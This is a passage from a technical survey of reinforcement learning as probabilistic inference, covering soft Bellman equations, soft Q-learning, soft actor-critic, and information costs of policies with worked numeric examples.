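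With deterministic dynamics and a known starting state, some policy matches the posterior exactly, so the gap between log p(O=1) and the best penalized score is zero. In the gamble, log p(O=1) is −0.824 and the best penalized score is −1.380. They differ by 0.556 nats because no policy can change the gamble's odds.

Rawlik and colleagues minimize the same divergence and prove that repeating the step leads to the best expected return. In the gamble, each round now divides the odds of the risky action by e, so the agent converges on the safe one. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) also adopts Levine's restriction and notes that, without it, a common approximation biases the inferred dynamics towards high-value states.

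The order of the two distributions in the divergence matters here too. Levine gives the example of an agent that gets a high reward for the actions −1 and +1 and a low reward for 0. Its policy can have only one peak. Minimizing KL(q_π ‖ posterior) puts the peak near one of the good actions. Methods that fit the policy to reward-weighted samples minimize the reverse divergence, which puts the peak in the middle, on the worst action.

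#### Several kinds of inference

"Planning as inference" can mean several calculations, which agree only when chance has little effect on outcomes. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) compares them. Marginal inference sums over all trajectories, as the messages above do. Another method picks the single most probable trajectory, which in the gamble is the risky action followed by the good outcome. A third picks the best fixed sequence of actions while averaging over chance outcomes, so it can't adjust later actions to earlier outcomes. The paper defines planning as a separate type of inference that averages over chance outcomes but maximizes over policies.

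They tested an approximate version on 5,000 small, randomly generated problems with a controlled amount of randomness. In highly random problems, it beat the other types, even when those were computed exactly. In nearly deterministic problems, exact versions of the two maximizing methods did better than the approximation.

*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) drops the optimality variables and puts the posterior on whole policies, with expected return as the log-weight. If the two candidate policies in the gamble are "always safe" and "always risky", this also gives "always risky" a probability of 0.27. The method doesn't favor policies for their lucky outcomes, because it averages return over chance before exponentiating.

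### What the agent doesn't know

So far the agent has known its rewards and dynamics. In reinforcement learning it usually has to discover them, and an action can be worth taking for what it reveals about them. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) objects that Levine's framework leaves out the agent's uncertainty about its rewards and dynamics. The framework's "posterior" over optimal actions therefore needn't resemble the probability, given what the agent has seen, that an action is in fact optimal.

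The example has N actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either +2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent considers both equally likely. All the other actions give slightly less than 1. The sensible plan is to try action 2 once and then stick with whichever of the first two actions is better. The regret is 3 if action 2 is bad and zero if it is good, so the average regret is 1.5.

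Action 2 has a 50% chance of being the best action, but its expected reward is 0, so a soft-optimal policy computed from expected rewards rarely chooses it. With 100 actions and a uniform reference, the policy chooses action 2 about once in 270 rounds at β = 1 and about once in 14,600 rounds at β = 5. O'Donoghue and colleagues found that the regret of soft Q-learning, which follows from Levine's equations, grows in proportion to the number of actions, N, even at the best setting of β. Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one possible environment from its beliefs and acts optimally for it, has a regret of 2 regardless of N.

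#### K-learning

Their fix, K-learning, averages exp(βQ) over the agent's beliefs about Q instead of exponentiating its best estimate. The weight of action 2 becomes (e^{2β} + e^{−2β})/2. With 100 actions and β = 5, the probability of choosing action 2 rises from 1 in 14,600 to 43%. Regret in the example never exceeds 2.2.

This is the same kind of exponential average that gave bad results in the gamble. It helps here because the agent can try an uncertain action, then repeat it if it turns out better than expected and avoid it if it turns out worse. The gamble's outcome is drawn independently each time, so a lucky draw doesn't make later draws any better. K-learning adds a bonus to each action's reward that shrinks as the agent gains experience with that action, and it sets β according to a schedule. Its regret bound matches the best one for Thompson sampling up to logarithmic factors.

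O'Donoghue and colleagues also tested DeepSea, a grid in which the agent finds the only large reward by moving right at every step. K-learning and Thompson sampling coped with large grids in both tabular and neural-network versions, but soft Q-learning didn't. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that methods from Levine's framework work very well where exploration isn't the bottleneck.

*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) defines the probability that the optimal policy visits a given state and takes a given action there. Suppose the reward at the end of a corridor is either +1 or −1, and each step towards it has a tiny cost. Turning back halfway is never optimal, so an agent that has started down the corridor should continue as if the reward were +1. Soft Q-learning in effect picks a direction at random at every step,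 so the number of episodes it needs to reach the end grows exponentially with the corridor's length. The paper's method, VAPOR, reaches the end in the first episode. On 57 Atari games, a simplified version matched the peak score of a comparable agent with a fixed entropy bonus, using about two-thirds as much experience.

### VIREL and the choice of temperature

*VIREL* (Fellows, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) raises a different objection, that the soft-optimal policy remains random at any finite β, even after the agent has learned everything about its task. Always taking the most probable action in each state would remove the randomness, but that action can be wrong.

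In their counterexample, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other leads to a state with k further actions, none of which gives any reward. An agent that maximizes reward plus entropy gets a bonus of up to log k for choosing at random among those k actions. With k = 10, a temperature of 1 and no discounting, it chooses the branch with no reward 79% of the time.

This failure depends on using an entropy bonus. Under a KL penalty towards uniform choice in each state, random choice among ten actions gets no bonus, and the agent takes the rewarded action 73% of the time. Sensitivity to temperature is harder to avoid. Suppose the second branch leads to a hundred doors, one of which gives a reward of 2 and the rest nothing. At β = 1 the branch's soft value is only 0.06, because selecting the right door takes a lot of information. The agent's most probable first action is to take the sure reward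 of 1 until β exceeds log 99 (about 4.6).

VIREL's policy is proportional to exp(Q/ε), where the temperature ε measures how badly the agent's learned action values violate the Bellman equation. A large error makes the agent explore, and as the error goes to zero the policy settles on the best action. The action values are ordinary ones, with no entropy included. On simulated robots, algorithms derived this way matched soft actor-critic, a leading maximum-entropy method, on simple tasks and beat it on complex ones such as controlling a humanoid. But one of the successful variants kept the weight on entropy constant, so the adaptive temperature can't account for all of the improvement. The adaptive variant needed an extra scaling factor to be stable.

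### When is a policy change a true Bayesian update?

The exponential tilt looks like Bayes' rule. For the change in policy to count as a Bayesian update, Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, also requires the new policy to be a conditional distribution from the same joint distribution as the reference. That joint distribution covers actions, context and the signal that prompted the change.

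The mouse passes the test if the signal is the sight of the cheese. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the cheese is equally often on either side, so the mouse's moves average out to the 50/50 reference. If the cheese is instead on the left 75% of the time and the reference stays 50/50, the mouse goes left 65% of the time, so 50/50 can't be its prior for those moves. The policy is still soft-optimal, but it is no longer a Bayesian update on the sight of the cheese.

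For a single decision with bounded rewards, one can always invent a signal that satisfies Ortega's condition, and the optimality variable is such a signal. The condition is more restrictive when the agent can observe the signal, because the reward must then match the evidence. Up to a baseline, β times the reward plus any future value must equal the log-ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. For the mouse's move towards the cheese, that log-ratio is log(0.8/0.5) = 0.470 nats. The log-ratio is the same whether the signal is used to predict the move or the move is used to infer the signal, so an observer who sees only the move should raise the probability of cheese on that side from 0.5 to 0.8.

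Behaviour doesn't reveal the baseline, which may differ from one context to another.

### A posterior without a goal

The equivalence relates a policy to a probability model, but the agent does not have to contain that model. A lookup table with the entries 0.8 and 0.2 reproduces the mouse's posterior exactly without representing cheese, success or reward. Training does not have to involve inference either. Levine derives a method that subtracts each action's log-probability from its reward and then follows an ordinary policy gradient, without computing any messages.

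Any policy that uses only actions the reference allows is also a solution for some reward, such as r(s,a) = τ log[π(a|s)/π0(a|s)]. With this reward, the soft value of every state is zero and the policy is soft-optimal whatever the dynamics. By this definition, a mouse that turns left 80% of the time without looking is as good at pursuing left turns as the other mouse is at pursuing cheese. Its return is τ times its information cost. An observer who may choose the reward after seeing the policy can therefore attribute every nat of information cost to a goal, so the cost is evidence about a goal only when the observer has specified that goal independently.

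## How do soft Q-learning and maximum-entropy methods learn under the penalty?

The message equations of control as inference require knowing the rewards and dynamics in advance. An agent learning from experience can still estimate which policy is best under the information penalty. Most methods do this by solving an equation for the soft value.

### The soft Bellman equation

Suppose an agent takes action a in state s and then behaves optimally, penalty included. Let Q(s,a) be its expected future reward minus its expected future charges, leaving out the charge for choosing a. With a discount factor of γ,

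Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')]

where V(s') is the best attainable score from the next state. Choosing an action in state s is the one-step problem with Q in place of the reward, so the best policy is again the exponential tilt of π0, and its value is

V(s) = τ log Σ π0(a|s) exp(β Q(s,a))

These two lines make up the soft Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation has the largest Q in place of the log-sum-exp.

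In a single state with action values 1 and 0 and a uniform reference, the soft value at β = 1 is log[(e + 1)/2] = 0.620, and the better action has probability 0.731. At β = 5, the soft value is 0.863 and the probability is 0.993. Each soft value is the expected action value minus the KL divergence from the reference, in nats, divided by β. This is 0.731 − 0.111 at β = 1 and 0.993 − 0.653/5 at β = 5.

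Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015) prove in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* that the equation has exactly one solution, even though V appears on both sides. If two guesses at Q differ by at most ε anywhere, their soft values also differ by at most ε, because adding ε to every action value in a state raises its soft value by exactly ε. Discounting then shrinks the gap to at most γε. Two different solutions would have to stay the same distance apart and also move closer together, which is impossible. For the same reason, an agent that applies the equation repeatedly approaches the solution from any starting guess.

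For example, let both actions lead back to the same state, with rewards 1 and 0, β = 1 and γ = 0.9. The equation becomes V = 0.620 + 0.9V, so V = 6.20. An agent that starts from V = 0 gets 0.620 on the first pass, which cuts its error from 6.20 to 5.58. Each further pass removes a tenth of the remaining error.

### G-learning and the winner's curse

Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table of action values. After each step, it moves the entry for the last action a little towards the reward plus γ times the largest entry for the next state. Early in training the entries are noisy, and the largest is often an overestimate. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize.

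Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the estimate of each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger estimate averages 0.5, the soft value at β = 1 averages 0.217, and the plain average of the two estimates is unbiased. But when one action really is better, the plain average undervalues the state.

Fox and colleagues designed G-learning to move from one extreme to the other. It updates with the soft value under a fixed reference policy and raises β in proportion to the number of steps so far. They point out that some β between the extremes must give an unbiased update, because the update changes continuously with β. They couldn't determine that β from this argument, so they chose the rate of increase from five preliminary runs.

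The experiments used an 8 × 8 grid in which moves sometimes slid sideways. When the cost of each step was noisy, G-learning had less bias and learned better policies than ordinary Q-learning and several methods designed to correct Q-learning's errors. Early in training, even an algorithm that only evaluated the uniform policy did better than Q-learning.

G-learning also made the agent explore more safely. In another grid, the shortest path ran along a cliff, and the agent moved at random a tenth of the time. The Q-learning agent followed the edge and kept falling off. To avoid falling near the edge, an agent must rule out downward moves, which incurs a high information penalty. The G-learning agent therefore took a longer route through squares where random moves did no harm.

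By the end of training, β is large and the penalty has little weight, but the KL divergence itself is large. The agent on the first grid had nine actions, so in any state with a single best action, its KL divergence from the uniform reference approaches log 9, or 2.197 nats.

### Soft Q-learning for continuous actions

G-learning sums over every action, which is impossible when an action is a motor torque that can take any value in a range. The sum becomes an integral, and drawing actions in proportion to exp(βQ) is hard when Q is a neural network with many peaks. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues solved the sampling problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) by training another network to turn random noise into actions. Training moves each sampled action towards higher Q and pushes the samples away from one another, so they spread over all the good actions. Without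 that push, the network would settle on a single peak, much like DDPG, a method that learns a deterministic policy.

Soft Q-learning gives the agent an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty, which makes it a maximum-entropy method. The bonus covers future steps as well as the present one, so the agent looks for states in which it will have many good options, unlike an agent that merely randomizes over ordinary action values.

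In one experiment, a simulated snake earned a reward for swimming fast in either direction and a larger one if it swam far enough forwards. Every soft Q-learning run ended up swimming forwards, compared with 80% of DDPG runs. In a maze whose upper passage was blocked, every soft Q-learning run found the lower one, compared with 60% of DDPG runs. In the other DDPG runs, the policy had committed to the wrong direction before finding the larger reward or the lower passage.

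### Soft actor-critic

Soft Q-learning converges only if its sampling network closely matches exp(βQ). Soft actor-critic (SAC) avoids this requirement by estimating the value of the agent's current policy. It alternates between two steps. First, it trains a "critic" network to estimate Q for that policy, including the entropy term. Then it updates an "actor" network, which represents the policy, to bring it closer to exp(βQ). It does this by minimizing the policy's KL divergence from that target within a convenient family of distributions, usually bell curves.

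*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) proves that exact versions of these steps never make the policy worse and converge to the best policy in the family, if there are finitely many actions. The neural-network version has no such guarantee. It trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to counter the kind of overestimation that G-learning addresses.

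SAC performed about as well as the other methods on easy simulated tasks and much better on hard ones. Soft Q-learning also learned all the tasks, but more slowly than SAC and with worse final results. With SAC, a small four-legged robot also learned to walk in about two hours of real-world training.

For the simulated tests, Haarnoja and colleagues replaced SAC's random actions with the mean action in each state. This changes any measurement of the information penalty, because a policy that always takes one exact value from a continuous range has an infinite KL divergence from a uniform reference, while the original random policy has a finite one.

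The actor network also introduces error. Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020) found in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* that a network mapping each state directly to a bell curve over actions often misses the best curve for that state. This had little effect on test scores, but it made the data the agent collected less useful.

Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026) describe SAC as still among the most widely used algorithms in deep reinforcement learning. In *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, they compared six variants of its critic in about 27,000 training runs on 14 tasks, without changing the policy's objective. The standard critic learns from single steps, and training it on stored sequences of steps instead gave the clearest improvement in continuous control. This variant had the highest peak score on five of seven tasks, even though the sequences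 came from older policies and the method did not correct for that. None of the variants improved on SAC when the actions were discrete.

### Why value learning can be policy learning

Policy-gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly, in whichever direction raises the penalized return. They look quite different from Q-learning, which fits a table or network to predicted returns. Under an information penalty, the two are closely related. Rearranging the exponential tilt gives

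Q(s,a) = V(s) + τ log[π(a|s)/π0(a|s)]

so a set of action values contains a policy, in the differences between actions, and a state value, in their overall level. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, show that the gradient of the squared error in Q splits in the same way. One part is the policy gradient, multiplied by τ. The other part fits V to the penalized return.

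Suppose the agent chooses between the two actions with rewards 1 and 0, with β = 1, a uniform reference, and both estimates starting at 0. It picks each action half the time, so on average a unit gradient step on its squared error raises the first estimate by ½ and leaves the second unchanged. This step is the sum of a policy-gradient part, which raises the first estimate by ¼ and lowers the second by ¼, and a value part, which raises both by ¼.

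Adding a constant to all the action values in a state leaves the policy unchanged, so the policy gradient can't determine their overall level. Levine uses this fact to explain the extra term in the Q-learning gradient. For the gradients to match, the agent must also learn from actions drawn from its current policy. *A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q* (2017) proves the weaker claim that the two methods reach the same result when trained to the optimum.

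Schulman and colleagues built a Q-learning method whose progress on Atari games closely matched that of A3C, a policy-gradient method. They suggest that the equivalence partly explains why Q-learning works even though its value estimates are often very inaccurate. The equivalence also means that training a network to predict returns, rather than to choose actions, doesn't by itself make the resulting policy more goal-directed.

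### Entropy bonuses reward delay

With N actions and a uniform reference policy, the KL divergence equals log N minus the policy's entropy. An entropy bonus therefore gives the agent τ log N more reward per step than a KL penalty does. If every episode has the same length and every state has the same number of actions, this difference is the same for all policies, so the two objectives have the same solution.

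The constant does affect behaviour when the agent can end the episode, because each extra step earns it again. Suppose an agent can either finish, for a reward of 1, or wait, at a cost of 0.1, and then face the same choice. At β = 1 and without discounting, the soft Bellman equation gives these results:

| | KL charge against a coin flip | Entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finishing at each step | 0.548 | 0.095 |
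| Average number of steps | 1.8 | 10.5 |
| Return | 0.92 | 0.05 |

The agent with the entropy bonus loses nearly all of its return. Choosing at random earns a bonus of up to 0.693 per step, which outweighs the 0.1 penalty for waiting. If waiting carried no penalty, the agent would put off finishing forever. A KL penalty is never negative, so it can't reward an agent for waiting, but it can lead an agent to end an episode early to avoid further penalties.

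Both agents have the same reward function and differ only by a constant that papers often leave out. An observer who saw only the second agent waiting might wrongly conclude that it didn't care about finishing.

### Robustness to changed rewards and dynamics

A policy that spreads its probability over several good actions loses less when one of them stops working. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) make this precise in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* by proving that a policy's return plus its entropy equals its worst return over a certain set of altered reward functions. Maximizing return plus entropy therefore also maximizes this worst-case return.

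The same argument works for a KL penalty. Here an adversary can change the rewards from r to r̃ as long as exp(β(r − r̃)) averages at most 1 under the reference policy, so it can lower some rewards only by raising others. In the example with rewards 1 and 0 at β = 1, the worst change against the soft-optimal policy makes both rewards 0.620, which is the soft value. If the agent always takes the better action, the adversary can push that action's reward down toward 0.307 by raising the other without limit. The soft-optimal policy therefore has a higher worst-case expected reward, although it earns less under the original rewards.

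To be robust to changes in the dynamics, the agent must also train on a pessimistic reward, which combines the logarithm of the true reward with a bonus for unpredictable next states. With this reward, Eysenbach and Levine prove a lower bound on the true return under a set of altered dynamics whose size is at least the policy's entropy. The true reward must be positive, and calculating the pessimistic reward may require detailed knowledge of the dynamics. Eysenbach and Levine also stress that the policies are robust only when the weight on entropy is fairly large.

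In one of their experiments, a robot learned to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers then put an obstacle in the way. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes and often got past, while the deterministic policy almost always hit the obstacle. The four-legged robot learned to walk with SAC only on flat ground but could also walk on slopes, push through wooden blocks and step down stairs. Haarnoja and colleagues credit entropy maximization for this, though they didn't compare the robot with one trained without it.

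### Penalties that fade and penalties that last

The methods so far measure departures from a fixed reference policy, usually the uniform policy. Trust-region methods penalize the agent for departing from its previous policy, which prevents sudden changes during training. Munchausen RL does this implicitly by adding a multiple of the log-probability of the agent's last action to its reward. Kleuker and colleagues describe a general update with one term for entropy and another for distance from the previous policy. SAC has only the entropy term.

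The next table shows the difference for the two actions with rewards 1 and 0. The agent starts with equal probabilities for both actions. The penalty is 1 per nat of KL divergence from its previous policy, so each round multiplies the odds of the better action by e.

| Round | Chance of better action | KL from previous policy (nats) | KL from coin flip (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
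| 2 | 0.881 | 0.067 | 0.328 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.005 | 0.653 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00003 | 0.693 |

The penalty for departing from the previous policy shrinks to zero as training converges, even though the agent now takes the better action almost every time. A penalty near zero shows that the policy has stopped changing. Summing the penalties from all the rounds doesn't give the policy's KL divergence from the coin flip either. The sum is 0.229 nats, and it would be smaller if the agent learned in smaller steps.

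Fox and colleagues prefer a fixed reference for another reason. They compared G-learning with Ψ-learning, a method related to these trust-region updates. In Ψ-learning, the values of actions that seem bad keep moving further from those of good ones, so if noise makes a good action look bad early on, the agent has to unlearn the accumulated penalty. G-learning did better in their noisy gridworlds.

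#### A planner as the reference

*A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* uses a moving reference that is usually better at the task than the policy. Its agents learn a model of their environment and plan by simulating many sequences of actions, giving more weight to those with high returns. A policy network proposes some of the sequences. In TD-MPC2, an earlier method of this kind, the network maximizes its own value estimates without having to stay close to the planner, so it can drift towards actions the planner rarely tries, for which those estimates are unreliable.

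The paper's method, PO-MPC, penalizes the network for its KL divergence from the planner. Because stored plans come from older versions of the agent, another network learns to approximate the planner's choices and serves as the reference. The policy update is the same as TD-MPC2's when the penalty weight is zero, and essentially the same as that of another method, BMPC, when only the penalty is used. On a set of difficult tasks for a simulated humanoid, PO-MPC had an aggregate score of 723 with a weight of 1 and 744 with a weight of 9, compared with 255 for TD-MPC2 and 590 for BMPC. The gains were small on seven easier tasks, where PO-MPC scored about 940, compared with 886 for TD-MPC2 and 936 for BMPC.

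Because the planner already pursues the task, a policy with a low KL divergence from it is probably competent. The same policy could have a large KL divergence from uniform choice.

### The designer's entropy target

SAC's results depend heavily on the temperature τ, and the right setting varies with the scale of the rewards. Haarnoja and colleagues (2018) therefore let the algorithm adjust the temperature. The designer chooses a minimum average entropy, and the agent maximizes return subject to that minimum. As *Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2021) explains, the temperature rises or falls to bring the policy's entropy closer to the minimum. Haarnoja and colleagues expect the final entropy to equal the minimum in most cases, because the best policy without the constraint would be deterministic.

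This changes what we can infer from a trained policy's entropy. Suppose the two rewards in the example double, from 1 and 0 to 2 and 0. With τ fixed at 1, the chance of the better action rises from 0.731 to 0.881, and the information cost rises from 0.111 to 0.328 nats. With an entropy target of 0.582 nats, τ doubles instead and the policy and its information cost stay the same, so only the temperature reflects the larger rewards.

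A common entropy target for continuous actions is minus the number of action dimensions. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance* (2023), which trains a controller for an underwater vehicle with 18 action dimensions, sets the target at −18. The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative, and if each dimension runs from −1 to 1, an entropy of −1 matches a uniform distribution over about 18% of the range. The KL divergence from uniform choice is then log 2 + 1 = 1.693 nats per dimension, or 30.5 nats per step across all 18 dimensions. Any agent that meets the same target with the same action ranges has the same average KL divergence per step, regardless of its task or performance.

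A designer can also set a minimum temperature. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) trains an underwater robot to follow pipelines, with an entropy target of −1.8 and a minimum temperature of 0.018. If the temperature reaches that minimum, the entropy can settle above the target, and its value again depends on the size of the rewards.

The target applies to the average entropy over the states the agent visits, so the entropy can differ from state to state. Haarnoja and colleagues chose this so that the agent could explore where the best action was uncertain and act more predictably where it was clear. The task can therefore still affect which states have a high information penalty, even when the designer has in effect set the average.

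## How much information does a given level of reward require?

Fixing the temperature or an entropy target limits how much information the agent can use, and the return follows from that limit. To judge a trained policy, we instead start from the return and calculate how much information it requires. For a fixed reference policy π0, let C(J) be the lowest information cost of any policy whose return is at least J. The value-information curve plots C(J) against J. C(J) is zero when J is no higher than the return of π0, because the agent can follow π0.

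### From the soft value to the curve

Let V_β be the soft value at the start of the episode, the highest attainable return minus 1/β times the information cost. No policy can score above V_β, so every policy π satisfies

information cost of π ≥ βJ(π) − βV_β

A policy whose return is at least J must therefore cost at least βJ − βV_β. This holds for every β, so the best lower bound comes from the β that makes the right-hand side largest. The soft-optimal policy π_β meets its own bound exactly. As β grows from zero, its return rises continuously from that of π0 towards the maximum, so for every J in between some π_β has exactly that return. It follows that

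C(J) = max over β ≥ 0 of [βJ − βV_β]

This operation is called the Legendre, or Legendre–Fenchel, transform. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) describes it as a way to re-encode a function with its slope as the variable. Here the slope of βV_β at β is the return of π_β, and the slope of C at that return is β.

The formula also shows that the curve is convex, because each β contributes a straight line in J with slope β, and the maximum of a set of straight lines is convex. The slope of the curve at a given return is therefore the β whose line attains the maximum there. This β is the number of nats that the next unit of return requires, and τ = 1/β is the return that the next nat brings. *Hierarchical State Abstractions for Decision-Making Problems with Computational Constraints* (Larsson, Braun and Tsiotras, 2017) starts from a limit on how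 far the policy may depart from a prior policy that takes little computation. The Lagrange multiplier on that limit, which acts as a penalty per nat, is 1/β.

With the axes swapped, the curve gives the best return for each amount of information. *An Algorithm for Computing the Stratonovich's Value of Information* (2022) studies such functions for several measures of information. For mutual information, the function is increasing and concave, so each extra nat allowed adds less return than the one before.

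### The price of the last mistakes

In the mouse and cheese example, with a coin flip as the reference, βV_β is log[(e^β + e^−β)/2]. A success rate of 0.9 gives a return of J = 0.8, and βJ − βV_β is largest at β = log 3. At that β, βJ = 0.879 and βV_β = log(5/3) = 0.511, so the mouse needs 0.879 − 0.511 = 0.368 nats of information.

| Success rate | Return | Least information (nats) | Slope β | Nats per unit of return since the row above |
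|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.193 | 0.693 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.368 | 1.099 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.693 | ∞ | 1.63 |

Raising the success rate from 50% to 60% takes 0.020 nats, but raising it from 90% to 100% takes 0.325 nats, about sixteen times as much. The information needed per additional point of success grows without bound as the rate approaches 100%, although the total stays finite.

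A mouse limited to less than 0.693 nats has to randomize, because any fixed choice of direction has a KL divergence of 0.693 nats from a coin flip. *Optimal measures and Markov transition kernels* (2010) proves more generally that, under certain conditions, deterministic behaviour is strictly worse than the best random behaviour when information is limited.

The curve is only a lower limit. The mouse that always turns left lies 0.693 nats above it, because a return of zero requires no information. (Subtracting the curve from a policy's cost is one way to separate the part that serves a goal.)

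### The likeness to data compression

Rate-distortion theory studies how short a message can be if the receiver tolerates some errors. Its central function is the least mutual information between the original and the reconstruction at a given average error, or distortion. For an agent, the state is the original, the action is the reconstruction and lost reward is the distortion. The mouse's curve is identical to the rate-distortion curve of a fair coin, whose outcomes also require 0.193 nats (0.278 bits) each when reconstructed with 20% errors.

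For a mouse that has to go left or right, 0.278 bits is the average per mouse that one message shared by many mice can approach. Suppose a lookout can see where the cheese is for each of a thousand mice and sends them all one message. The lookout could tell 600 mice where to go and leave the other 400 to guess, which takes 600 bits and gets 800 mice to their cheese on average. A code that spreads the errors over all the mice can achieve the same success rate with fewer bits, and as the number of mice grows, the best codes approach 278 bits per thousand mice. With a single mouse, the lookout must send a whole bit or none.

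Tishby and Polani face the same difficulty in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, because coding theorems concern very long messages and an agent's run may be short. They suggest imagining either that the run restarts endlessly or that many decision processes share one processor. They expect both interpretations to give tight limits but leave the question to later work.

Rate-distortion theory compares each reconstruction with the average over all reconstructions, whereas C(J) uses a reference fixed in advance. The two agree for the mouse because its moves average out to a coin flip.

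### Control information and INFO-RL

Over many steps, information costs add up just as rewards do, so they obey a Bellman equation of their own. Let D(s) be a policy's expected information cost from state s onward. Then

D(s) = Σ π(a|s) [log(π(a|s)/π0(a|s)) + Σ p(s'|s,a) D(s')]

In *Future Information Minimization as PAC Bayes regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, Tishby (2012) calls this kind of penalty control information. The INFO-RL algorithm, which he developed with Jonathan Rubin and Ohad Shamir, combines the equation for control information with the ordinary equation for value. Because the reference policy stays fixed, the combined equation is the soft Bellman equation, and each setting of β gives one point on the value-information curve.

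In the three-state chain, the optimally controlled agent incurs 0.406 nats at each visit to state 2 and 0.131 at each visit to state 1. The equations are

D₂ = 0.406 + D₁/12 and D₁ = 0.131 + D₁/4 + 3D₂/4

and their solution is D₂ = 0.459 and D₁ = 0.633. If each step has a reward of −1, this agent is soft-optimal at β = log 2 and takes 1.21 steps on average from state 2. At β = 0.223, the soft-optimal agent takes 1.97 steps and needs 0.167 nats. Drifting takes 4 steps and no information, so the agent can halve its travel time for 0.167 nats, while cutting the average from 1.21 steps to 1 takes another 0.234.

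Tishby also connects low control information to robustness, using a PAC-Bayes bound from learning theory. The bound limits how far a randomized policy's score on limited data can differ from its true score. In the common form, the limit grows with the square root of D/n, where D is the policy's KL divergence from the reference π0 and n is the number of observations. The other terms don't depend on the policy, so a policy that stays close to π0 has less room to fit accidents in the data. Tishby uses this to show that INFO-RL's policies tolerate uncertainty about the rewards.

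The guarantee requires choosing the reference before the data come in. A policy with a high information penalty loses the guarantee but may still be robust.

### Information-to-go

Tishby and Polani count more than the agent's choices. Starting from a state s and an action a, they compare the probability of the whole future with a prior in which every later state and action is independent of the rest:

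information-to-go = E log [p(s₁,a₁,s₂,a₂,… | s,a) / (p̂(s₁) π̂(a₁) p̂(s₂) π̂(a₂) …)]

In their version p̂ is uniform over states, and π̂ is the policy's average action under that uniform distribution. Each further step, from s and a to s' and a', contributes two terms:

log[p(s'|s,a)/p̂(s')] + log[π(a'|s')/π̂(a')]

The left-hand term is the environment's response, which is large when an action makes the next state predictable. The right-hand term is the decision complexity, the information the agent needs to choose an action. To motivate this measure, Tishby and Polani imagine replacing every junction in a maze with a roundabout, where a driver decides only whether to exit or continue, so a route becomes a sequence of binary decisions.

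Tishby and Polani tested the method on a maze in which each step had a reward of −1 until the agent reached the far corner. The route became shorter as they allowed more information-to-go. At small β the agent wandered almost at random and reached the goal late. At very large β it took a shortest route, using a policy with the least information-to-go among those that do so. They did not prove that their algorithm converges, but it settled on a single policy for each finite β.

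*A space of goals* (Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues, 2021) points out that counting information in the environment's response can create a hidden incentive to take fewer steps. In a deterministic world with 25 states, every step adds log 25 = 3.219 nats whatever the agent does, so an agent that reduces its total information also takes shorter routes. According to the paper, such policies stay noticeably goal-directed even under tight information limits. This is hard to reconcile with the near-random walk in Tishby and Polani's maze, unless the information count stops at the goal in one case and continues in the other. If it continues, the incentive disappears because every route adds 3.219 nats per step forever.

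Archer and colleagues therefore keep only the decision term. They measure it against the policy's average action in the states it visits before reaching the goal. On a 5 × 5 grid with four moves, going from a corner to the centre required 5.42 bits and going from the centre to a corner required 1.42, although both trips are four steps long.

Both numbers come from counting routes. When the goal is the centre, the agent needs all four moves equally often, so its average action is uniform. Six of the 256 four-move sequences are shortest routes, which gives log₂(256/6) = 5.42 bits. When the goal is a corner, no cell lies beyond it, so the agent only ever needs two of the moves. Six of the 16 sequences of those two moves are shortest routes, which gives log₂(16/6) = 1.42 bits. Against a fixed uniform reference, both trips would require 5.42 bits.

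The walls also helped when information was scarce. The agent could drift along them into a corner, and it lost only time when it bumped into one, whereas a wrong move near the centre usually took it away from a central goal. Archer and colleagues note that a penalty for hitting walls would substantially change this result.

### Directed information

An agent can also use the state without needing anything new from it. Suppose the cheese stays on the same side for ten rounds and the mouse finds it every time. After the mouse's first move, an observer can predict the other nine without seeing the cheese. Directed information counts only what the states add to such predictions:

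I(S→A) = Σ I(S₁,…,S_t ; A_t | A₁,…,A_{t−1})

The mouse's total is 0.693 nats for the first round and zero for the rest.

Engineers use this quantity when a sensor sends data to a distant controller. Tanaka, Sandberg and Skoglund (2017), in *Transfer-Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, use it as a proxy for the data rate the connection needs. They also study a version that uses only the last n actions, and prove that for a given policy, raising n never increases the total. With n = 0, the mouse's total is 6.93 nats.

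Tanaka and colleagues contrast their objective with KL control, which needs a predefined reference policy. Directed information doesn't need one, because the policy's own past actions serve as the reference. But the problem is generally no longer convex, so their algorithm may not find the best policy, although it converges to a point that satisfies the necessary conditions for an optimum.

#### A recursion for directed information

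Tiomkin and Tishby (2017), in *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value*, give the agent a memory of its last state and action. Each step then adds only what the new state tells about the new action beyond that memory:

I(s,a) = I(S';A' | s,a) + E[I(S',A')]

In a deterministic environment the memory already determines the next state, so the total is zero for every policy.

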